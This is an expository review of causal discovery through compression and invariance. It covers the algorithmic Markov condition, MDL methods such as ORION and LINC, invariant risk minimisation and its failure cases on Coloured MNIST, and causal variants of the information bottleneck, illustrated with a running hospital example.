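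These counts also depend on the coding language, and in some languages the reverse order is shorter.

### Mechanisms that share no information

A sender can describe the reversed chain in fewer than 250 bits by transmitting the 32 causal numbers with a short program that converts them into the 50 reversed ones by the rules of probability. The shortest description of the ten distributions is therefore essentially the same length whichever chain the receiver wants. With the causal chain, however, a sender can compress the factors separately without making the total description longer. *Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2010) turned this property into a condition that a causal graph must meet.

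They measure shared information with Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Here K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that produces both, so I(x : y) is the number of bits a sender saves by compressing them together. Two objects are algorithmically independent if this saving is at most a fixed constant. The definition applies to single objects, whereas statistical independence concerns how often values occur together.

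Janzing and Schölkopf imagine a source that sends x-values to a machine, which turns them into y-values. P(X) describes the source and P(Y | X) describes the machine. If the two descriptions share a lot of information, something must connect the source and the machine besides the values that pass between them. For several variables, the condition is that the following equation holds up to a constant:

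K(P(X_1, …, X_n)) = K(P(X_1 | direct causes of X_1)) + … + K(P(X_n | direct causes of X_n))

If no graph meets the condition, Janzing and Schölkopf reject them all and suspect a hidden common cause, a biased selection of cases or a feedback loop. In the hospital example, the reversed chain fails because its factors share information, roughly the 87 bits of the count. The causal chain would also fail if hospitals with many exposed patients tended to have careless laboratories, perhaps because poverty causes both. P(X) would then help describe P(Z | Y).

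The condition can also reject a graph for a harmless reason. Liang and colleagues give the example of a cause X with variance σ² and an effect Y equal to X plus noise of the same variance. Storing σ once for both mechanisms shortens their joint description, so they are not algorithmically independent, and the condition, read strictly, rules out X → Y.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is about how many mechanisms change, so it is a separate assumption from algorithmic independence, which is about whether one mechanism gives information about another. The count for the hospitals uses both assumptions. Sparse shifts keep the causal factorisation down to 32 numbers, and independence means that no joint encoding of those numbers would be much shorter. In the last row of the table, the three graphs would tie even if the mechanisms were perfectly independent.

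### Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable code

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical methods use minimum description length (MDL) instead. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) lists two concessions this requires. Researchers have to choose a class of models in advance, and MDL measures the description length of a dataset rather than of the distribution that generated it. The substitution is reasonable if the class is rich enough to contain the true mechanisms and the sample represents the distribution well.

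Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, connect the two measures. They consider a code that states P(X), the x-values, P(Y | X) and then the y-values. Its expected length is

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + H(X, Y)

The entropy H(X, Y) is the average number of bits it takes to encode the data once the receiver has the distribution. It is the same for both causal directions, so the direction with the simpler pair of mechanisms has the shorter code.

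Researchers dispute how much this justifies. Mian, Kamp and Vreeken (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery and Intervention Detection over Multiple Environments*, take it to show that description length gives, on average, the same answer as Janzing and Schölkopf's condition. Liang and colleagues reply that neither criterion follows from the other. Janzing and Schölkopf ask for the shortest description of an already fixed distribution, whereas a sender of data may choose a simpler distribution that fits slightly worse.

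Description length may not distinguish cause from effect when the data come from a single environment. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018) describes a case where Y equals X plus independent noise and both are Gaussian. A model from Y to X has the same form and number of parameters as one from X to Y, so with enough data the two description lengths are equal. Methods that infer direction from one environment need another asymmetry, such as a curved relation between cause and effect.

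### Description-length methods for several environments

Mian and colleagues designed their method, ORION, for problems such as studying a rare disease when no single hospital has enough cases. An undiscovered fault in one hospital's diagnostic device would count as an intervention there. ORION encodes one causal graph for all the environments. For each environment, it then encodes which variables have lost some or all of their causes, the functions that link effects to causes, and the remaining errors.

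ORION builds the graph one arrow at a time. It calculates how many bits an arrow saves and subtracts the number that the opposite arrow would save. A saving of s bits arises by chance with probability at most 2^−s, so a net saving of 10 bits would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. When an arrow enters the graph, all environments share the bits needed to state it. If the arrow still adds more bits than it saves in one environment, the code records an intervention there. ORION later removes any arrow whose removal shortens the message.

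In simulations with ten variables, Mian and colleagues measured how often the inferred graph implied the wrong effects of interventions, on a scale from 0 to 1. ORION scored between 0.42 and 0.45, and a version of LiNGAM that handles several datasets scored between 0.52 and 0.58. ORION was also about twice as good at identifying which variables the interventions had targeted.

These results support using description length to infer causal graphs, but they provide little evidence about shared mechanisms. ORION encodes the functions separately in each environment, even when they are identical. It infers the direction of many arrows by assuming that the noise is small, and this would work even if the environments did not differ.

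Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2023), in *Learning Causal Models under Independent Changes*, do let environments share functions. Their method, LINC, works as follows:

1. Start with a Markov equivalence class, which another method can supply, and consider each graph in it.
2. For each variable, consider ways of sorting the environments into groups. The variable has one mechanism within a group and different mechanisms in different groups.
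3. Pool the data within each group, fit a curve that predicts the variable from its direct causes in the graph, and calculate the description length.
4. Add up the lengths for all groups and variables, and choose the graph and grouping with the smallest total.

The curves are Gaussian processes, which can approximate any continuous function. The description length in step 3 includes the bits for the data given the curve, a penalty for the curve's complexity, and another penalty that depends on the values of the causes. The number of possible groupings grows from 52 for five environments to 115,975 for ten, so when there are many environments, Mameche and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with a faster method that clusters the environments.

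One example uses three variables in five environments. The mechanism of Y is the same in four environments and changes in the fifth. When the code predicts Y from its cause, two functions give the shortest description. A single function fits badly, and a third lengthens the description of the model more than it shortens the description of the data. If the mechanisms of the other variables change in all five environments, predicting in the non-causal direction takes five functions and still fits less well.

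A mechanism can shorten the description even if it does not stay fixed in most environments, as long as it recurs. Suppose each mechanism in the hospital example has two versions, which can occur in any combination. The causal factorisation then needs 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 numbers, plus one bit per variable in each hospital to say which version applies. Once all eight combinations occur, the reversed chain needs 8 + 16 + 8 = 32 numbers, because each of its factors depends on several mechanisms.

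Mameche and colleagues therefore assume that mechanisms change independently of one another, rather than that shifts are sparse. They prove that, under this assumption, LINC's score identifies the whole graph as the number of environments grows without limit, provided that there are no hidden variables and the noise does not depend on the environment. For finitely many environments, they give a lower bound on the probability of success. The bound starts to apply at about six environments if every mechanism has two equally common versions, but at about 80 if the rarest version occurs in only a fifth of the environments.

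*On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Wildberger, Guo and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the conditions of this approach by allowing hidden common causes if their values stay fixed within each environment. *SpaceTime* (2025) extends the approach by applying description length to time series, in which mechanisms can change over time as well as between places.

In simulations, LINC did at least as well as two methods that count how many factors change under each graph, including the one in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. LINC's advantage was clearest with few environments. It also worked when every mechanism changed, a case where counting changes does not help.

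However, LINC identified the direction of causal arrows well even when nothing changed between environments. The simulated effects were mostly curved functions of their causes plus independent noise, and a model in the reverse direction usually cannot take that form. Some of LINC's success therefore comes from the shape of the functions rather than from shared mechanisms.

Mameche and colleagues also tested LINC on measurements of eleven proteins and lipids in human immune cells, from experiments that stimulated or inhibited parts of the system. Without information about which experiment affected which molecule, LINC gave the direction reported in the biological literature for 14 of 17 links, only two more than the nonlinear counting method. LINC also started from the correct equivalence class, so it did not have to infer which molecules were connected.

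### Why likelihood does not register reuse

A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the data, and most machine learning models are trained to maximize it. Liang and colleagues point out that likelihood depends only on a model's outputs. Suppose one program stores a neural network for the first environment and only a pointer to that network for the second. Another program produces identical outputs with a separate, elaborate calculation. Both programs have the same likelihood on any data, although only the first reuses a mechanism.

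The two hospital chains differ in the same way. In every hospital, both assign the same probability to any given patient record, so likelihood cannot distinguish between them.

Researchers in causal discovery usually ensure that only one graph can achieve the highest likelihood, either by restricting the models or by assuming that they know where each intervention acted. Liang and colleagues instead leave the distributions unrestricted and add the length of the program to the length of the data.

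### Finite codebook complexity and algorithmic causality

In their scheme, a sender first transmits a program that computes a codebook, which assigns a codeword to every possible record. The sender then transmits the data in that code. Finite codebook complexity is the length of the shortest such message. If l(T) is the length of the program's index in an agreed list and l(p) is the length of the coded data, the quantity to minimise is

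2 l(T) + l(p)

The factor of 2 arises because the message has to mark where the program ends and the data begin, and the simplest way to do this doubles the program's length.

The list must leave out programs that never finish. Liang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can pick out all the programs that always halt and produce a valid codebook, so they allow only certain kinds of program, which can still represent every distribution to a chosen precision. The resulting message length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, up to a constant. The bound is useful for choosing a model only if some programs are shorter than others in the chosen language. If every distribution is written as a full table, all the programs have the same length, and minimising the total message length is the same as maximising likelihood.

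The programs they consider store general mechanisms first and then attach them to particular variables. For example, a program could store the rule that falling objects accelerate downward at 9.8 m/s² and apply it to apples in Europe and iron balls in Asia. Gravity differs slightly between the two places, but storing a second value is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the program.

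Liang and colleagues define causation in terms of the program that compression selects. X algorithmically causes Y if the selected program contains a mechanism for Y given X and none for X given Y. The relation can hold for all inputs, or only locally for some. In the ten hospitals, a code that adds bits for each parameter selects the causal chain, so X algorithmically causes Y.

This notion is weaker than ordinary causation. It describes a program chosen by a particular method and does not guarantee what would happen if someone intervened on X. Liang and colleagues recommend it only when nobody knows where the interventions acted, and they regard randomised experiments as more convincing where they exist. The notion also depends on limited data, because as the dataset grows, the program's length becomes negligible beside the data's, and programs that compute the same distribution become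 practically equal.

### What the two propositions prove

Proposition 22 assumes a language that stores each mechanism as a full table of probabilities. One variable's mechanism changes between environments, while the joint distribution of the other variables stays the same. In each environment, at least one of those other variables is not a cause of the first. Liang and colleagues compare the length of a program with separate factors to the length of a table of the whole joint distribution in every environment, and prove that the ratio approaches zero as the variables take more possible values.

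In the proof, the factorised program is at most about 2/v as long as the joint tables, where v is the number of possible values per variable. This bound is an eighth for 16 values, but it guarantees no saving for binary variables like those in the hospital example. The factor of 2 arises because the factors need about twice as many digits for their product to be exact. According to the proposition, the ratio also vanishes as the number of variables grows, but the ratio in the proof does not shrink if v stays fixed.

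The comparison in Proposition 22 is with joint tables, so the result corresponds to the difference between 32 and 70 in the hospital count. It does not show that the causal factorisation is shorter than the reversed one.

Proposition 23 addresses reuse more directly. Its language has a shared catalogue of M mechanisms, each with a short name, and the program has to fill N places with them. The program can name a mechanism for every place, which takes N log2 M bits, or it can first choose k mechanisms and then state which of them goes in each place. Liang and colleagues prove that the second method is shorter if k is small relative to N and less than half of M, and that its advantage shrinks as k grows.

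Naming a mechanism separately for each of ten environments takes 42 bits if the catalogue contains 18 mechanisms. Choosing a short list first, then naming each environment's mechanism from that list, takes 18 bits in total for a list of two, 33 for four and 43 for seven, so a list of seven saves nothing.

The proposition compares two ways of writing down a set of mechanisms, not two causal directions. It supports the causal factorisation only if that factorisation needs fewer distinct mechanisms, which the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis assumes. The proposition also takes the catalogue as given, so its bit counts leave out the bits needed to state the mechanisms themselves.

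### Two experiments with small samples

Liang and colleagues tested the approach on synthetic data with only ten samples per environment. The first experiment had ten environments. X followed a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, whose mean differed between some environments. The relation between X and Y was the same everywhere. The true number of distinct distributions for X was two, four or seven, and the method could choose from a catalogue of 18.

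Likelihood alone tended to select the true number of distributions, and sometimes more. Minimising the total message length favoured fewer. Moving from two distributions to seven adds about 24 bits to the program, which the coding scheme doubles to 49, and with 100 samples the extra distributions often did not save that many bits in describing the data. When Liang and colleagues increased the sample size in the seven-distribution case, the method selected more distributions.

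Every candidate program in this experiment has X causing Y and already contains the correct P(Y | X), so the result concerns only how many versions of P(X) to store.

The second experiment compared the true direction, from X to Y, with its reverse. In each of its five environments, Y was aX plus noise, and both X and the noise were Gaussian. The slope a and the two variances changed between environments, but values recurred, so eight distinct numbers described all five. A reversed model can fit each environment equally well, so likelihood could not determine the direction even with unlimited data. Calculating the reversed parameters from the true ones gives 11 distinct numbers, so a code that gets longer with each distinct number can favour the true direction.

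With ten samples per environment, the shortest message again used fewer mechanisms than the true model (fewer than eight numbers), because the method treated parameters that differed as shared. So when samples are small, compression storing a mechanism once is only weak evidence that the environments share it. The catalogues also made both experiments easier, because they included the correct values or close matches.

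Liang and colleagues suggest that similar pressure could act on large language models, which have to fit a large part of the internet into a finite number of parameters. But training such a model minimises its error in predicting the next word, and by their own argument this error does not measure reuse inside the model. They leave open whether language models store each mechanism once and reuse it.

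### Compression needs the right kind of variation

The hospitals illustrate the exception tax that Dittrich and Kinne describe, the extra bits a rule needs when its correlation breaks down. In hospital A, the rule that Y equals Z with probability 0.95 needs 0.29 bits per patient, and the rule based on X needs 0.72. In hospital C, where the laboratory entry is usually wrong, the first rule needs 3.90 bits, while the rule based on X still needs 0.72. In a mix of patients from hospitals like A and C, the rule based on X gives the shorter description once more than about 12% come from hospitals like C. Dittrich and Kinne predict such a threshold, beyond which stable representations give shorter descriptions.

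A learner can avoid the extra code length if it recognises hospital C and has data from it. An exception stating that Y equals Z only 10% of the time there takes about 5 bits and shortens the code to 0.47 bits per patient, which is less than with X. Dittrich and Kinne therefore expect stable representations to have the advantage when resources are too tight to accommodate such exceptions easily.

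Compression favours causal representations only when interventions are plentiful and mechanisms are roughly modular, the two conditions that Dittrich and Kinne set. Likewise, using the causal order saves no parameters when no mechanism changes between environments or when all of them change in every environment.

Dittrich and Kinne propose to test their account by training networks with the same architecture and data on different ranges of environmental change. If they are right, networks should tend to resemble an animal's brain more closely when the changes in their training better match those the animal encounters, even among networks that are equally accurate in familiar conditions.

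## Learning compact representations by invariance or by causal influence

Invariant causal prediction and the description-length methods start from variables that already mean something, such as exposure, illness and a laboratory result. An image classifier starts from pixel brightnesses. Arjovsky and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that causation happens between the things the camera captures, not between pixels. If a camera pointed at a cow turns slightly, almost every pixel changes although the cow does not, and a pixel that showed a hoof may now show grass. No fixed subset of the pixels corresponds to the cow, so a search through subsets cannot find it. The same problem arises with words. "Good" affects the reader of a film review differently after "not" than after "very", so the causal variable is closer to the reviewer's opinion than to any single word.

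A learner therefore has to compute a representation with a variable for something like the animal's shape. Some methods search for a representation that has the same relation to the target in several environments. Others are designed to keep only the part of the input that influences the target, and can work from a single environment if other causal knowledge is available.

It can be unclear whether an image is a cause or an effect of its label. Arjovsky and colleagues recall Schölkopf's view that a handwritten digit is an effect of the concept its writer had in mind. In a dialogue between two fictional students, they reply that classifiers usually predict labels that people assigned after looking at the image, which makes the image the cause. If people everywhere label images in the same way, that relation is stable, and training on data pooled across environments has a good chance of working.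 This reasoning doesn't apply to an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result, because nobody derived the label from the image.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input X into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction of Y. The representation elicits an invariant predictor if a single w has the lowest possible average error in every environment. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, this means the average of Y given a value of Φ(X) is the same in all environments where that value occurs.

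Across hospitals A and B, a representation that keeps only X meets this condition, and one that keeps only Z does not.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses Φ and w to solve a constrained problem:

minimise the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments

subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

The constraint excludes unstable features, and the sum favours informative ones. Without the sum, a representation that gives the same output for every input could be a solution, since it satisfies the constraint whenever the target has the same average in every environment.

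Checking the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment at each step of learning Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalising the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but this distance is a poor measure of how close Φ is to the right answer. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier's coefficient on that feature grows to compensate, so the distance drops to zero only when Φ removes the feature entirely.

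They therefore fixed w at the number 1, since Φ can absorb any scaling, and penalised the slope of the error at that point. Their practical method, IRMv1, is:

minimise over Φ the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The slope is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error. The constant λ sets the weight on invariance. With λ = 0, the method is pooled training.

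For linear relations, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a representation that meets the constraint in enough training environments meets it in all environments. About d − r + d/r training environments are required, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features in the representation, and the environments must differ in sufficiently varied ways. The inputs can be the causal variables themselves or linear mixtures of them. In simulations with ten causal and ten non-causal variables, including some with mixed inputs, IRMv1 was usually orders of magnitude more accurate than pooled training. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations.

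### Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a test of IRM by adding a colour that plays the same part as the laboratory result in the hospitals:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25. The result is the target.
3. Colour the image red if the target is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

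A perfect reader of digits is right 75% of the time in every environment. A predictor that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. The accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were as follows:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
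| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 recovered most of the accuracy that pooled training lost, without any information about which feature was spurious. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the comparison was not quite fair, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings of IRMv1 partly by its accuracy in the test environment and chose those of pooled training arbitrarily. When the later paper repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods and squared error as the loss, IRMv1 still easily outperformed pooled training. But choosing settings from the training environments alone would have led to an IRMv1 network with a notably higher test error than a predictor that always outputs zero.

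### A colour-dependent predictor that passes the test

Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether some non-invariant predictors might keep both the error term and the penalty low. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that they can, using a version of Coloured MNIST with only two input bits.

The label, the digit class and the colour are each 1 or −1. The digit class differs from the label with a fixed probability, and the colour differs from it with a probability c that depends on the environment. With the original probabilities, a very large λ gives the right predictor, which ignores colour. The paper then lowers the digit class's error rate from 0.25 to 0.1 and sets c to 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments. The digit class now predicts the label better than colour does in both environments, which should make the problem easier.

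The next table lists the predictions when the digit class is 1, followed by half the average squared error in each environment. When the digit class is −1, the predictions for the two colours swap and change sign.

| Method | Colour 1 | Colour −1 | Error, c = 0.2 | Error, c = 0.25 | Error, c = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
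| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on colour even more than pooled training does, and it has a higher error in the test environment. The reason is visible in the algebra. Let a be the prediction when the digit class and colour are both 1, and b the prediction when the digit class is 1 and the colour is −1. The penalty is zero in an environment if

a²(0.9 − 0.8c) + b²(0.1 + 0.8c) = a(0.9 − c) + b(c − 0.1)

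Both sides of the equation are linear in c, so a pair of predictions that satisfies it for two values of c satisfies it for every value. One solution is a = b = 0.8, which does not depend on colour. Another is a = 0.96 and b = 0.29. IRMv1 yields the second because its error is lower in the training environments, and adding more environments with c below 0.28 does not change this result.

The exact constraint excludes this solution because it requires the average of Y to be the same across environments for each output of the representation. The penalty only requires the errors to balance over all outputs together, which is a single condition per environment.

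All three predictors in this example have the same sign as the digit class, so they classify every case identically and the damage is limited to their confidence. In the paper's experiments with neural networks on coloured images, using the new probabilities, IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training instead of worse. The failure became clearer with an architecture that processed the digit and the colour separately.

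Even the exact constraint can lead to a poor choice when several predictors are invariant. The paper describes two features with values −1, 0 and 1, each related in the same way to the average of Y in every environment. The first feature gives an error of 0.47 everywhere. The second gives 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ rises as the feature takes the uninformative value 0 more often. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second feature, whose error can approach 0.50 elsewhere.

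Finite samples also cause difficulty, because two samples almost never show exactly the same relation. The paper imitates sampling error by changing the digit class's error rate from 0.25 in all three environments to 0.245 in the first, 0.255 in the second and 0.251 in the third. If the penalty is enforced strictly, the only solution is then to predict zero for every input. A moderate λ avoids this, but there is no established way to choose it.

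### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked what IRM achieves with unlimited data from each environment. Their model has a label that is 1 or −1 and two groups of hidden features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the mean and variance of environmental features depend on the environment. The learner observes a function of all these features and could in principle recover them from it.

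If that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the training environments outnumber the environmental features. When they don't, the solution with the lowest error also uses environmental features.

For example, suppose the environmental features of animal photographs are greenness and brightness, measured so that the averages for camels are the negatives of those for cows. For cows, the averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the same amount of noise throughout. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both environments. The best classifier for the sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM can use the sum, and it will because this lowers the error. A third environment would usually break the coincidence. In a new environment where the averages for cows are −2 and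 −1, the sum would average −3 for cows, and the classifier would tend to mistake them for camels.

With 100 environmental features, IRM needs at least 101 environments. That is slightly fewer than Arjovsky and colleagues' bound, which is about 111 if there are also 10 invariant features, but few datasets come from so many distinct settings. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with fewer environments, a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower error than the invariant predictor if those features are informative enough.

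Coloured MNIST needed only two environments because colour is a single feature. Success there is little evidence that a method will work on photographs whose backgrounds can vary in hundreds of ways.

When the observed input is a nonlinear function of the features, even many environments may not be enough to learn an invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data and all the features for inputs outside that region. Few training inputs fall outside it, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the region, and the predictor behaves like one trained on the pooled data. If the environmental correlations reverse there, it can be wrong about 97.5%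 of the time.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training a network would produce it. A low penalty therefore does not guarantee invariance beyond the range of the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of the error across environments.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a more hopeful result for the exact constraint. If the inputs and labels have finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic functions of underlying parameters, then almost any two training environments are enough to identify everything that is invariant. An analytic function's behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. If the probabilities only vary continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not be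 enough, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover.

### Repairs to the objective

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace some failures to the invariance principle itself. They prove that linear classification requires much stronger restrictions on how environments may differ than linear regression does. Even under those restrictions, invariance is insufficient when the invariant features contain all the information about the label. For example, if an animal's shape fully determines its label, invariance gives no reason to drop the background, because a representation that keeps both shape and background also has the same best classifier in every environment.

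Ahuja and colleagues add a limit on how much information the representation carries. They prove that this limit addresses key failures of this kind and preserves the success of invariance when the invariant features are not fully informative. The limit can remove the background because the background is redundant once the representation includes the shape. Compression helps find the stable features here, but only in combination with invariance.

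*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different objective, MRI, and compares it with IRMv1 on two variants of Coloured MNIST. On one variant, MRI had a test loss of 0.29, against 0.47 for the better of two versions of IRMv1, 0.73 for pooled training and 0.24 for an ideal predictor. On the other, the corresponding losses were 0.64, 0.69, 1.44 and 0.58. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a classifier that always gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, so neither method learned much on the second variant that carried over to the test.

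### The ordinary information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced, compresses an input X into a representation T while keeping information about a target Y. Its measure is mutual information. I(X; T) is the average number of bits that one saves in describing X by knowing T, and it is zero if the two are independent. The method minimises

I(X; T) − β I(Y; T)

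A larger β favours keeping information about the target, and a smaller β favours compression.

The bottleneck does not distinguish causes from other predictors. In hospital A, X provides 0.28 bits of information about illness and Z provides 0.71, so a bottleneck with room for only one keeps Z, the feature that fails in hospital C. Researchers have tried to correct this by replacing mutual information with a measure of causal influence.

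### Directed information and causal compression

*Causal Compression* (Wieczorek and Roth, 2016) studies two series of measurements taken at the same times, such as the activity of two genes. Wieczorek and Roth want to find which time points in one series influence the other, without first working out the whole causal network. They cite Vapnik's advice to avoid solving a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand.

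Their measure of influence is directed information. Writing do(Y) for an outside intervention that sets Y, the directed information from X to Y is

I(X → Y) = average of log [P(X | Y) / P(X | do(Y))]

Directed information from X to Y compares what we learn about X by observing Y with what X is like after someone sets Y. In hospital A, a positive test result is good evidence of illness, but typing "positive" into a patient's record does not make the patient ill. The directed information from illness to the test result is therefore 0.71 bits. In the other direction it is zero, because the probability of each test result is the same whether we observe that someone is ill or make them ill.

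For two time series in which influence never runs backwards in time, the definition becomes a sum:

I(X^n → Y^n) = sum over times i of I(X^i; Y_i | Y^{i−1})

X^i stands for the values of X up to and including time i, and Y^{i−1} for the values of Y before time i. Each term measures how much the X series helps predict the current value of Y once Y's past is known. Wieczorek and Roth mostly use a version with X delayed by one step, which leaves out simultaneous effects. The ordinary mutual information between the series then splits into three parts: influence from past X on Y, influence from past Y on X, and simultaneous coupling, which has no direction.

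Directed information follows a chain rule. For any sets of variables A, B and C with no members in common,

I(A, B → C) = I(A → C) + I(B → C | A)

The last term is the influence of B on C beyond what A accounts for. It is zero exactly when adding B to A leaves the directed information unchanged. Suppose a gene's activity on Monday affects a second gene on Wednesday only through the first gene's activity on Tuesday. Once a selection includes Tuesday, adding Monday does not increase the directed information. Among selections with the same directed information, the smallest therefore leaves out Monday. This is what Wieczorek and Roth mean when they call causal compression equivalent to sparsity.

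To avoid trying every subset of time points, they multiply each X_i by an adjustable weight and add random noise of fixed size. A time point with a weight of zero contributes only noise, so it drops out. The method solves the following problem, where d_i is the square of the weight on X_i:

maximise the directed information from the weighted, noisy series to Y

subject to d_1 + … + d_n < κ

A greedy algorithm starts with a small limit κ and raises the weights in small steps, so time points enter the selection one after another as κ grows. Without the noise, the directed information would depend only on which weights were non-zero, and the problem would again be a search through subsets. The calculation assumes Gaussian data, but the method can replace the measurements with scores based on their ranks because directed information does not depend on the scale of each variable.

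In a test with 500 samples from an artificial network, the method correctly recovered three links from X to Y, four from Y to X and two simultaneous ones. Wieczorek and Roth then applied it to gene activity in 52 patients taking interferon and ribavirin for hepatitis C, measured just before treatment and on five days over the next four weeks. They analysed two genes that interact in the body's response to interferon, STAT1 and IFIT3, separately in the 27 patients who responded well and the 25 who responded poorly.

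Among those who responded well, the simultaneous coupling between IFIT3 and STAT1 disappeared, and the IFIT3 level before treatment had a more prominent influence on later STAT1 levels. Among those who responded poorly, the coupling was largely intact. Wieczorek and Roth present this as a demonstration, and they had no known network to compare the result with. The genes affect each other within hours, but the measurements were days apart, so most of their interaction would appear as simultaneous coupling, whose direction the method cannot determine.

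Causal compression uses one time-ordered distribution and does not compare environments. The two groups of patients could count as two environments, but the method analyses each group separately. It therefore supports only part of the argument that links causes, stable predictions and short descriptions. It shows that a small selection can preserve all of one series' measured influence on another, but not that the selected relations would hold in a new environment or shorten a joint description of several environments. The direction of influence comes from the time order, not from compression. A hidden process that affected first one series and then the other would look like influence between them.

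### The causal information bottleneck

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, keep the form of the ordinary bottleneck but change what the representation must preserve. They minimise

I(X; T) − β I_c(Y | do(T))

The second quantity is the causal information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that results from intervening on T. Since T is only a summary of X, nobody can set it directly. Simoes and colleagues define setting T to t as setting X to one of the values that t summarises, chosen at random:

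P(y | do(t)) = sum over x of P*(x | t) P(y | do(x))

Here P*(x | t) is the probability of choosing x, and in practice they treat all values of X as equally likely before t is known.

One of their toy models concerns the body mass of mice and mutations at four positions in a gene. The mice come from a laboratory strain and a wild-derived strain, and the laboratory mice are heavier by one unit for reasons unrelated to these mutations. The mutations have the following effects:

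| Mutations | Effect on body mass |
|---|---|
| Neither position 1 nor position 2 | 0 |
| One of positions 1 and 2 | +1 |
| Positions 1, 2 and 3 | +3 |
| Positions 1 and 2 but not 3 | +4 |

Position 4 has no effect on body mass. But 70% of wild-derived mice and 30% of laboratory mice have a mutation there, so it helps to predict body mass by indicating the strain. Keeping this information can improve an ordinary bottleneck's objective but not the causal bottleneck's.

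The 16 combinations of mutations have only four different effects, so the ideal representation has four values. With all the weight on causal influence, the method found exactly this grouping in 95% of runs. The grouping shows that a mutation at position 3 matters only when positions 1 and 2 are also mutated. Simoes and colleagues report that the ordinary bottleneck failed to find the right grouping when a variable such as strain affected both the input and the target.

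The method did not know the equations of the model. It did know the joint distribution and the fact that strain was the variable to adjust for. It could therefore compare mice within each strain and average the results:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over strains s of P(s) P(y | x, s)

If no variable affects both the input and the target, there is nothing to adjust for, and the causal bottleneck reduces to the ordinary one. A user who wrongly assumed there was no such variable for the mice would get the ordinary bottleneck's result, which uses position 4.

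The toy models have few variables, each with few values, and Simoes and colleagues expect larger problems to need better search algorithms. Their aim also differs from IRM's. Position 4 doesn't help someone change a mouse's weight, but it does help them guess the weight of another mouse from the same population whose strain is unknown. Using it becomes a problem only if the relation between the mutation and the strain changes, as it might in another laboratory's mice.

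### A causally aware bottleneck for new environments

In *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, Javidian (2026) considers a learner that has complete data from one source environment and must predict the target variable in another environment where nobody has recorded it. A bottleneck compresses only the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, the remaining variables carry no further information about the target. The method relies on the assumption that the target has the same conditional distribution given its blanket in both environments.

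In Javidian's opening example, the target has a few direct causes, no effects, and many spurious features that are positively correlated with the causes in the source environment but negatively correlated with them in the new one. The bottleneck restricted to the Markov blanket had a typical error of 1.02 in the new environment and explained 82% of the target's variance. Given all the variables, its error was 10.03, far worse than always predicting the average.

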